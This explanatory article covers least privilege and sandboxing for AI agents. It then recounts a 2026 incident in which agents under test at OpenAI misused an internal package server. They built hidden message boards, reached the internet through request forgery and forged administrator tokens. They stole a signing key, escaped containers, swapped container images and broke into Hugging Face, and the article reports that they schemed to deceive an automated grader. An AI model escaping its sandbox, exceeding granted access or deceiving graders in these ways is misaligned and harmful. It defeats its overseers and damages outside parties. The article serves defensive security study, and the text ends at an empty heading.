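# Least privilege and sandboxes for AI agents: why write access to package registries and build systems keeps failing

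## Least privilege, sandboxes and the systems that build software

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or person should hold only the permissions a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. One way to enforce this rule is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes, networks and credentials a running program can use, so that a program that misbehaves can damage only what is inside. Both ideas are decades old, and engineers now apply them to AI agents. An AI agent here means a program in which a language model picks an action (run a command, edit a file, open a web page), receives the result and picks the next one, often for hours and without a person checking each step.

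An agent that writes software can rarely work in complete isolation. It needs packages, the ready-made pieces of code that other people publish. It often also needs access to the build system (also called CI/CD), the automated service that tests, builds and releases software when the code changes. GitHub Actions is one example. Both kinds of access grant more than they appear to, because a package server or build system acts for its callers with its own permissions, and other machines later run its output. In July 2026, for example, agents under test at the AI company OpenAI reached the public internet through the internal server that supplied their packages. Computer scientists had described the underlying problems between 1973 and 1988.

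### Four principles from 1975

The classic statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a survey of how computers with many users can keep those users' data apart. They acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws rarer and less serious. Four of them apply directly to agents and packages.

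*Least privilege* means that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges needed to complete the job. Its main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that access is denied unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through and goes unnoticed in normal use. The same choice arises in egress control, which limits the outside addresses a machine may contact. An administrator can list the allowed addresses (an allowlist) or try to list all the dangerous ones.

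*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. This is difficult because the system must reliably identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. Coding agents are a modern example of the difficulty. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the chip maker's AI security testers, points out that the application hosting an agent can inspect a command before it starts but cannot monitor what the command does after launching another program. The testers therefore want the operating system to enforce the limits on every process in the sandbox.

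*Least common mechanism* means sharing as little machinery as possible between users. Any shared mechanism could carry information from one user to another, and it has to satisfy the most demanding of them. Package servers exist to be shared, so every organisation that runs one departs from this principle. Saltzer and Schroeder would not have called that an error, because they wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings". To them, a departure was a reason to examine the design until one could show that the trouble was under control or unimportant.

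Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had failed to thrive. This weakens least privilege, because a narrow permission is worth little if some route into the system never checks it.

The 1975 survey also includes a question that anticipates much of the trouble with agents: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Checking whether O'Hara currently has access to the file is only the start. One must also check whether O'Hara can change the list of people who have access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

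### Lampson's confinement problem

Two years earlier, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described a customer who runs a borrowed program on private data. Even if the system blocks all unauthorised access, the program can still send its owner the data it legitimately received. Confinement means running an arbitrary program so that it cannot do this.

Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data to its owner. It might write to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or create a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends. It might send a message to another process. It might encode data in the bill for its services, since the owner must get a copy, or vary its load on the machine to signal a second program that measures the machine's performance.

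One of the examples needs no permission to write. Some systems block one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A confined program with read-only access to a file can therefore hold it open to mean "one" and close it to mean "zero", and a partner outside learns which by trying to open the same file for writing. With two more files to keep time, the two programs can pass a stream of bits. Programs can communicate through any state that one can change and another can observe, whatever its designers meant it for.

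Lampson called leaks of this sort storage channels. He thought they were fairly easy to block once found, but that it was hard to identify every kind of storage the system provides. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that system designers could close storage channels with little loss of efficiency, but that blocking signals sent through timing and load would slow the system unreasonably.

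Two of Lampson's rules matter for agents. The first, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is sufficient for confinement, but Lampson called it quite impractical. The second, transitivity, is more useful. It requires that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the called program must be confined as well. A program counts as trusted only if the customer believes it will neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak it.

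A sandboxed agent is like Lampson's borrowed program, and a package server is like the program it calls. A server connected to the internet is not confined, so the agent's confinement depends on the server being trustworthy in Lampson's sense, which includes having no flaw that would let the agent use it to escape confinement. Lampson was concerned about secrets leaking out, but tools and instructions can also reach an agent through the same paths.

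### Hardy's confused deputy

The third idea comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write in its home directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the company lost its billing information.

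Hardy asked who had made the mistake. The customer had no permission to touch the billing file and never did. The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Hardy traced the mistake to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used the customer's authority for one job and its own for another, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given request. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of a caller who lacks them.

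Adding more checks did not help much. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each new exception made some previously safe program unsafe. He proposed using capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that names an object and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would hand over a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and a customer without a ticket for the billing records could not send output there. Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose operating system was based on capabilities, so his claim that they must be the foundation of any system deserves some caution, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on that claim.

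### One package, from source to installation

A small library that converts dates between formats passes through several stages on its way from author to user. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, defines these stages and gives a real example of an attack on most of them.

The library begins as source code in a repository. The maintainers can change the code directly, and strangers can propose changes for the maintainers to accept. At this point the code runs mainly on the developers' own machines. SLSA's examples include an attack on the programming language PHP, in which an intruder broke into the project's own code server and inserted two malicious changes.

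The build system then turns source into a package. Its instructions usually sit in the same repository as the source, so a person who may edit the code can often edit the build too. The build runs on machines that may belong to the project or to a hosting company. Many projects also test proposed changes automatically, so a stranger's code can run on a build machine before anybody has accepted it. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the intruder compromised the build platform, without changing the source, so that the platform added malicious behaviour during each build.

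To save time, a build job may save files in a build cache for later jobs to reuse. The cache then acts as what Lampson called a storage channel, and it carries executable code, because a job that loads the files runs them. This is dangerous when the later job has more permissions than the one that wrote the files. If a routine test job shares a cache with the job that releases the library, and can save to it, the test job can change what the release job runs without having permission to release anything itself.

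The finished library goes to an artifact registry, a server that stores and distributes packages, container images (bundles of a program with everything it needs to run) and other build products. PyPI serves Python programmers, npm serves JavaScript programmers, and JFrog Artifactory is a product that organisations run for themselves. Anyone with the publishing right can release a new version under an existing name, and that version runs on the machine of anyone who installs it. An intruder with this right doesn't need to tamper with the source code or the build. SLSA's example is Codecov, where somebody used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location users downloaded the product from.

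The last step is installation on a user's machine. The user chooses what to install and can be fooled by a package with a similar name. The library's code runs with the user's permissions, and many package formats let a package run some of its own code during installation. If the machine is used to build other software, the library becomes a dependency of that software, which then goes through the same steps. SLSA describes dependencies as highly recursive because each has its own source, build and registry, which can be attacked in the same ways.

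According to SLSA, configurations that force every release through the official stages are "almost impossible to get right and keep right", and excessive permissions and confused deputies are among the usual causes of failure. SLSA instead recommends provenance attestations, which are signed records of which source and build job produced a package, and concentrating trust in a few well-defended platforms that many teams share. This limits the slow, expert work of hardening to a few platforms and leaves software to check thousands of signatures.

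This advice is in tension with the principle of least common mechanism, since one flaw in a shared platform affects every team that uses it. But a company with forty home-made build servers will probably defend most of them badly. It could defend a single shared platform properly, though it would then have to make sure that no ordinary job can gain control of the platform itself.

### Tokens, proxies and borrowed authority

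Programs in this chain identify themselves with tokens. A token is a string that proves to a service who is calling and what the caller may do, and in the common case anybody who obtains a copy can use it. Some tokens carry their permissions inside them. As GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains, a server that receives such a token reads the permissions from the string instead of looking them up, and relies on a digital signature to show that nobody has edited them. If the server fails to check the signature, the caller has whatever permissions the caller claims. (GitLab runs a platform for hosting and building code.)

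A package proxy is an internal artifact registry that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies for machines without internet access. JFrog's *Remote Repositories* describes how this works in Artifactory. The proxy starts empty. When a client requests a package, the proxy downloads it from the public registry, stores a copy and passes it on. Later clients can receive the stored copy. The proxy may log in to the public registry with its own username and token. Clients cannot upload new packages to this kind of repository.

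That last restriction is narrower than it seems. JFrog's *Repository Management* describes two other repository types in the same product. An organisation uploads its own packages to local repositories, and virtual repositories present local and remote ones together. Whether a client can write to "the package proxy" therefore depends on the configuration and on the client's token. An administrator can restrict a remote repository to certain packages by pattern, but the default includes everything, which is the reverse of a fail-safe default. Google Cloud offers an alternative, in preview, that forwards requests and keeps no copies. That removes one shared store, though the server still makes outside connections for its clients.

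Server-side request forgery means making a server send a network request that the caller could not send itself. The caller supplies an address, and the server contacts it from its own position on the network, perhaps with its own credentials. This is the same problem as in Hardy's story, with a network connection in place of a directory. A package proxy is an obvious candidate because it normally fetches things for others. Such a request is abuse only if the operator did not intend the proxy to contact that destination.

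Prompt injection is text written to make an AI system that reads it follow the author's instructions. It works because language models receive their task and the material they read as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. According to NVIDIA, such text can reach a coding agent through repositories, proposed changes, the history of past changes, agent instruction files and responses from connected tools. If the agent runs with its user's permissions, a stranger who writes a comment can misuse those permissions through the agent, which makes it a "confused deputy". The common defence is to ask the user to approve each action, but NVIDIA's testers warn that people get used to approving without looking.

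### Why coding agents get this access at all

Agents depend on packages and build systems for their work, so withholding both is impractical, even though it would avoid most of these problems. JFrog, which admittedly sells package servers, says that nearly all code refers to third-party packages, and an agent that cannot install those packages cannot run the program it is supposed to repair. Developing software against tests also means running the code, reading the errors and trying again, so coding agents execute arbitrary code by design.

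Agents get access to build systems because of the same loop. Build systems run the tests that determine whether a change is acceptable, and teams increasingly place agents inside them to do routine jobs. Those jobs already have access to the repository, and some also have access to the release.

The usual compromise is to route package requests through a proxy. In its August 2026 technical report on the July incident, OpenAI says it wanted to give agents a usable computer, with a command line, Python, a browser and package installation, while controlling the network separately. Some tasks were meant to run without internet access. Internal package servers were supposed to allow necessary installations, reduce direct connections to the outside and make the service more reliable. These are sensible reasons, and they would have applied to any large build farm in the previous decade.

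### An agent that may only install packages

Imagine an agent in a sandbox, repairing a program. Its operator wants it to have no internet access and allows a single exception, "install packages". In concrete terms the operator has granted:

- a connection to one internal address, that of the package proxy;
- a token with permission to read packages;
- permission to run, inside the sandbox, whatever the agent downloads.

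The agent's effective reach is everything it can cause to happen, including through services that act for it and machines that later run what it wrote. To find it, the operator has to add what the proxy can do:

- The proxy can contact the public internet. It forwards requests for packages it does not yet hold, so a name chosen by the agent can travel outside, much as data could travel in Lampson's bill.
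- It can bring in anything that a stranger has published on the registries it serves, including text written to steer a language model.
- It can log in to outside registries with credentials that the agent does not hold.
- It can keep files that other sandboxes and build machines read. Even a client with read permission changes this store, since a first request adds a copy. If the token turns out to allow uploads, the agent can leave files there for others to find or run.
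- It can fetch from addresses that have nothing to do with packages, if it has a request-forgery flaw or a careless setting.
- It can issue tokens and change its own configuration for anyone it accepts as an administrator.

Much of this list is unnecessary for installing a package. GitLab says a client that only downloads files doesn't need the proxy's administration, configuration or token-renewal functions, and advises operators to block those routes from the sandbox. It also advises them to limit the proxy's outbound connections to the registries it serves, and to secure any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

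## OpenAI's package server as a way out of the sandbox, April to July 2026

Something close to the example above happened at OpenAI between April and July 2026. Agents that the company was training and testing used an internal package server to leave each other messages, then to reach the internet, and eventually gained control of the server itself. In July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's technical report. The main outside check is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later, so the account of the spring rests almost entirely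 on OpenAI's word.

### One server and one credential

OpenAI ran each run in its own container, a closed-off environment on a shared machine, behind the separate network controls described earlier. Runs got their packages from a copy of Artifactory that OpenAI hosted. Some workloads could also read web pages through WebCache, a service that applied central rules to what they fetched.

The containers were separate but shared a package server, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. A shared login makes it hard to tell which agent did what, although OpenAI lists poor attribution of network activity among the risks its controls were meant to reduce. It also let agents find whatever others had left on the server. According to METR, Artifactory does not isolate its users' activity, so agents could notice each other's package installations before any of them tried to communicate.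 Saltzer and Schroeder warn against this kind of sharing in their principle of least common mechanism.

### Messages that needed no break-in

An agent wrote a file to the server on 20 April, the earliest case OpenAI knows of. The company does not say what the file was for or what permission let the agent write it.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task effectively impossible. After reasoning at length, the agent attempted server-side request forgery against Artifactory. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

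On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents probing the server began to find such notes. They added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

OpenAI had handed out the shared credential so that agents could install packages, and according to OpenAI the agents used it to build the board "without exploiting a vulnerability". The permission to install packages also let agents in separate containers talk to each other, although nobody had decided that they should be able to.

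In its timeline, OpenAI calls the credentials it later withdrew "reader" credentials, but a reader should not be able to leave notes. JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, refers instead to "an upload credential left behind" in a 5 August update to *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). Neither company explains the difference.

The simplest explanation is that the credential allowed more than its name suggested. Alternatively, read access may have been enough for some kinds of message, because a package proxy may store the name a client requests along with whatever it fetches. That could explain messages hidden in names, but it is a weaker explanation for files with text in them, which is how OpenAI describes the May notes. A flaw could also have been involved. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65922* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute on a flaw that JFrog published in July,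 describes a way for users with limited access to write to restricted internal metadata. In the one June transcript that METR saw, an agent found a board that others had made from "properties", which are labels attached to stored files. But neither OpenAI nor JFrog connects this flaw to the board, and OpenAI's statement that the agents exploited nothing counts against this explanation. OpenAI could have tested whether the credential allowed writing by trying to write a file with it.

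### Internet access from 26 May

On 26 May agents reached the internet, which the agent of 8 May had failed to do. They used information on the board to exploit a request-forgery flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI's timeline is a little unclear about how far this access went at first. It lists 26 May as the day agents could relay requests to arbitrary outside hosts, but dates the first request to an arbitrary destination to 4 June. Perhaps the earlier access was narrower. On 12 June an agent sent a forged request to a programming interface that Artifactory offers on its own machine, and received the reply.

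On 26 May, other agents got further than intended without using Artifactory. OpenAI had given their workload permission to read the web through WebCache. The agents found six Hugging Face user tokens that strangers had left exposed in public, used them to write to Hugging Face, and set up a small relay program on its hosting service, through which they could reach other sites. The central rules evidently did not block requests that changed something on an outside site. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode contributed to the July intrusion, and the work was unrelated. The episode does suggest that closing the hole in Artifactory would not have been enough to contain the agents that day.

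Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI reports no countermeasure in response to this first missed warning, and agents still had both the board and the internet route a month later.

The delay also mattered because models learn from what earns reward in training, and the research model that later drove the Hugging Face intrusion was in training during this period. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for tools it was not supposed to use, especially when the expected tools were missing or broken, and that this probing had sometimes earned it reward. OpenAI names internet access through Artifactory, a route that was still open in July, as one example of a habit that developed this way.

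### Administrator rights and the outage

The agents that took over the server on 26 June were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. To prove success, an agent must retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from the target. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work, because it wanted to measure their full ability.

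Tokens expire, so Artifactory lets a client exchange an old token for a new one. An old part of the product did not properly check the signature on the token being exchanged. Starting from the shared credential, an agent presented a forged token that claimed administrator rights, and Artifactory issued a valid token with those rights. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-65616 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026) rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and describes it as letting non-administrators obtain a signed administrator token.

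The agent therefore used both a permission and a flaw in this step. It would have had to find another way in without the credential, and the credential's rights would have stayed limited if the flaw had not existed. Giving each workload its own credential would not have prevented the forgery, but OpenAI would have known which workload to stop.

The agents needed no further flaw for their next steps, because administrators are allowed to take them. Within about 20 minutes they had created two administrator accounts of their own. By 29 June they were running commands on the server through plugins, which are scripts that administrators can install to extend Artifactory. They also used the message board to share commands, results and credentials.

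The second missed warning came on 27 June, the day after the takeover, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a scan for open network services, inside the research environment. The people who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have dismissed the alert because a hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that resembles hacking. They also seem not to have known about the administrator accounts, since OpenAI reports finding an unauthorised account only when it investigated again on 5 July.

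That second investigation began only after the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that the server became unavailable late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI's responders found the unauthorised account, along with unauthorised repositories and plugins. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

### The rebuild, and what it left open

A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the parts of Artifactory that contained the token flaw, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. The company also reported the flaw to JFrog that day. According to METR, OpenAI attested that switching to the new server erased every message on the old board. At midday, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

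At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, an agent opened a page on a public bug tracker. OpenAI attributes the renewed access to a separate, previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory.

The message board came back the same day, this time with messages written in the names of directories that the agents created on the server. METR says they could do this with "the minimal permissions needed to install packages". They apparently did not have to log in. OpenAI had already removed the shared credential, and the agent that founded the main board noted in its reasoning that "we can browse Artifactory API without auth". OpenAI's timeline also records that callers without a login used the server's token functions that evening and the next day obtained access tokens valid for a year.

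Even after the credential was removed, the server gave callers without one much the same permission. This was arguably less secure than before, since a shared login at least shows that the caller once received one. The rebuild did make administrator rights harder to gain. Attempts on 9 July to gain them using the new tokens failed, and agents did not become administrators again until 13 July, when they used a different flaw to run code on the server and steal its signing key.

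OpenAI dates the new board's first message to about 16:00 on 8 July, while METR dates it to about 23:00. METR adds that the agent responsible had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create directories, and had made some test entries, so OpenAI's time is probably that of a test entry. METR also describes a smaller board that started about five hours before this main one. Its users requested discussion pages with made-up names from a software hosting service, and the proxy stored the names. The smaller board was a storage channel in Lampson's sense, and it worked through requests, which a package proxy is built to handle.

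Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They stored each file by cutting it into fragments and encoding the fragments as directory names. The part of the store that held the board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. METR looked at a sample of the rest and had the impression that fewer than 5% came from legitimate use. Most were traces of agents trying to reach pages related to their tests or to move data to and from other places. This part of the server was meant for fetching software but was hardly used for that, and a simple count of what it stored would have shown that something was badly wrong.

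On 9 July, one agent broke out of its container and gained full control of the virtual machine underneath. A second agent did the same later that night and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked that attempt, but they did not cover connections that Artifactory could make on the agent's behalf, and the agent got out that way.

### Why the agents looked for a way out

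In each of the spring episodes, an agent needed something that its environment did not contain, and the package server was one of the few things it could reach. ExploitGym reproduced this situation on a large scale. In OpenAI's experience, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

ExploitGym estimates, according to METR, that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the weakness that the task specifies, so an unsolved task may be impossible rather than very hard. Such tasks were not left in deliberately, as it is not always easy to identify them in advance. The subject of the test also pointed agents towards the package server. When the task is to attack existing software, an obvious idea is to download a different version of it or look for somebody else's attack.

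OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products offer, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. An agent with an impossible task does not finish early, so the effect of difficulty is hard to separate from the effect of time spent reasoning.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR reports that they already had answers to submit. Within hours of founding the main board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated grader to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. Hundreds of them instead worked on ways to deceive this grader, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a search for clues about how it worked. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such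 check, and that the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the answers they had.

METR's explanation of why the agents kept going after they had the flags deserves more weight, because it draws on the agents' own reasoning. But the transcripts were so long that METR left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found that the model often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

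Repairing the tasks would have removed much of the pressure, but it would be unwise to rely on repairs as a safeguard. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks but that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. Anyone who runs agents in large numbers should expect some to have impossible tasks, and should set permissions with those agents in mind.

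### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the tokens on the board. The next day agents uploaded datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets, and later run commands, when they processed the data. About 700 agents took part, roughly 95% of them on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, they had run code on 41 production workers (the machines that process datasets for the public site), obtained production credentials and some private data, gained administrator-level access to one of the connected clusters of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked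 the break-in to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about activity on its own systems. Early that day, its staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

### JFrog's fixes and the attacks that followed

JFrog published its fixes on 27 July, three weeks after OpenAI's first report. JFrog says its cloud customers were already protected by then, but customers who host Artifactory themselves, as OpenAI did, had to upgrade. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that JFrog fixed nine catalogued flaws, eight of them credited to OpenAI researchers. JFrog says OpenAI's models identified previously unknown vulnerabilities, so agents that were misusing the server presumably found some of those eight.

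Many of these flaws let users with few permissions gain more. The summary by NCSC-NL, the Dutch government's cyber security centre, includes the faulty token renewal and a way for users with limited rights to reach privileged authorisation material. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* (2026) describes a flaw that could allow unauthorised file writes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026) describes a request forgery flaw that let a user with only read access to one type of remote repository make Artifactory request an unintended address and return the response. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65618* (2026) describes a similar flaw in how the server checked certain addresses. These sources don't identify which of the two request forgery flaws, if either, the agents used in May or July.

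Both request-forgery flaws have a severity score of 6.5, which counts as medium. That may be about right for an ordinary company, whose staff can already reach the internet directly. But if an operator relies on the package proxy to keep agents offline, either flaw gives the agents a way out of the sandbox. Administrators who patch in order of severity score would fix the token flaw first and might leave these two for later, so sandbox operators need a different order.

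JFrog also concludes that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. It says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's dates if the count starts from the takeover on 26 June or the investigation on 5 July. The server that came online on 6 July had known weak points blocked, but it still contained the flaws that agents used on 8 and 13 July. The claim could be true if JFrog is counting from some later event. Fast repair helps only with flaws that somebody has found and reported, and in this incident the agents kept finding others first. Faster repair would also not have stopped the message board, which relied on permissions that the server granted.

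More fixes followed on 12 August. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026) records a minor leak of information about private software releases, whose discovery is again credited to a researcher at OpenAI. Another fix from that day is more relevant to the events of July. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42018* (2026), Artifactory could give an internal token for anonymous users to a caller who had not logged in, even when an administrator had switched off anonymous access. Switching off anonymous access is the natural response to a board that anyone on the network can write to, but it might not have been a complete fix on affected versions.

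On 28 August JFrog patched a separate, more serious flaw, CVE-2026-82329. MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.8, and an attacker needs no account to use it. According to SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release*, anyone who can reach the server over the network could gain administrator rights under the default configuration, and the research group watchTowr reported attacks as early as 1 September. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws known to be exploited the next day. The July upgrade did not protect against it, because JFrog's July fix had pointed customers to 7.161, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) lists every version before 7.161.20 as affected, apart from patched releases of older lines.

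On 11 September CISA added two of the summer's other flaws to the same list. One was the anonymous-token flaw. The other, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026), was that Artifactory checked a token's issuer and signature but not what the token permitted. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* that attackers also compromised a self-hosted Artifactory server run by OpenInfra Europe, an organisation for open-source infrastructure software.

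Upgrading fixes the flaw but does not cancel tokens an intruder has already created, so Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told SC Media that organisations should revoke and reissue every administrator token on any self-hosted server that had run a vulnerable version. He also advised them to have the machines that run the software verify its signatures and provenance themselves, because an Artifactory administrator can alter released packages and images that other systems already trust and fetch automatically.

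## From the package server to images, keys and build systems, and OpenAI's redesign

Agents at OpenAI had already tried the kind of tampering that Hogue-Spears warned about. In July they used their access to the package server to try to run code on other machines, and at Hugging Face they got a build system to run code for them. There is less outside evidence about the attacks on OpenAI's own systems than about the break-in at Hugging Face. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, though as a paid adviser.

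### A trusted image with different contents

To start a container, a machine requests an image by name from a registry, downloads the files and runs them. The name is only a label, and the machine relies on the registry to return the right contents. A package proxy usually serves its stored copy, so anyone who can change that copy under a trusted name controls what machines using the proxy run, even if the original image on the public registry is unchanged.

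From 9 July, an agent at OpenAI attempted such a change, trying to replace an image belonging to CyberGym, a hacking test related to ExploitGym. Other agents had used login details they found in a public archive to put their own images in an account at an outside hosting company, which OpenAI does not name. The agent then exploited a zero-day in how Artifactory stored images. The server interpreted a single request in two ways, so it fetched the agents' image from the outside account but filed it under the CyberGym image's name. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked.

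The agent aimed to make the target computer in its own test run the replacement, which would have given it control of the target and completed the task. The agent had no permission to run anything there, but OpenAI's test system automatically fetched and started images, with its own permissions, whenever it created or restarted a target. A shared build cache poses the same danger. Any other workload that requested the CyberGym image by name could also have received the replacement. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran it.

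To protect itself, a machine can request an image using its digest, a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents. It can then recalculate the fingerprint and reject any image that does not match, a check that is impossible with a name alone.

The flaw became public on 12 August as CVE-2026-66384. According to stack.watch's *Auth Write Outside Docker Cache Path in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), it let a logged-in user write data outside the intended part of the image cache. OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credential three days before the attack and has not said which login the agent used. The year-long tokens that callers without a login obtained on 9 July may have been enough.

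SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* lists a severity score of 5.3, lower than that of either request-forgery flaw, and CISA rated the technical impact as partial. These ratings may fairly describe the damage to the server, but the greater danger is to the machines that later fetch images from it. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its technical report, so OpenAI's agents may be the attackers behind that entry.

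AhnLab's *JFrog Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-66384)* lists 7.161 versions before 7.161.16 as affected, so some customers who had followed JFrog's July advice needed to upgrade again. An upgrade stops new substitutions, but an administrator would still have to find and delete any false image already in the cache.

### A signing key left in the cache

The agents stole Artifactory's signing key on 13 July by having the server fetch a Ruby package. The server processed data inside the package before checking that the data was safe, so it ran code it was only meant to store.

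The signing key is used to sign tokens, which shows that they are genuine. Anyone with a copy of the key can create a token with any permission, and the server will accept it. The June takeover had depended on a faulty signature check, but with the stolen key the agents could pass a working one.

Six days later, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model looked through parts of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. The model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release, but had different final training. The agents found the encrypted key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens, all left behind by earlier agents. They used these to forge a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Agents had already passed messages between runs through the cache, and now administrator rights had passed through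 it from one model's agents to another's.

Deleting accounts does not end this kind of access, because anyone who holds the key can forge another token and create another account. OpenAI notes that the agents therefore had no need to keep a hidden program running on the server. One agent created an administrator account at 16:48 UTC on 19 July, and responders deleted it about eight hours later, but this did not change the key. To end the access, operators must replace the key and make the server reject everything signed with the old one. That also cancels legitimate users' tokens, so few operators would do it without a reason, and OpenAI had apparently not yet noticed the theft.

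### From the server to the cluster and its build system

Artifactory ran in containers on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that starts containers and distributes them across many machines. Containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system. On 19 July, agents used a recent flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of an Artifactory container and take over the machine running it. Unlike the zero-days in Artifactory, this flaw was publicly known, so OpenAI could have looked for it.

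Agents then became administrators of the cluster, which let them start containers with almost any permissions they chose. OpenAI's report describes the cluster access immediately after the forged token, suggesting that one led to the other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) instead links the cloud access to the agents that broke out of the container, and attributes the forged token to a separate run. In both accounts, the agents started from the package server.

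The agents also copied tokens for the build system that served OpenAI's container environment, and read 956 secrets from the company's cloud credential store, including Artifactory's master keys and login details for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If build jobs can change the software that runs the sandboxes, someone with a build-system token may be able to weaken the sandboxes for every later run. OpenAI reports no altered build, but says the agents used stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. These potentially exposed a limited part of the container environment to the internet.

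The monitoring tool had raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identity at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents gained control of the machine Artifactory ran on and started their privileged containers. At 17:34, an agent captured its flag with a working attack on the target program, as the test required.

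### A draft change that ran a build job

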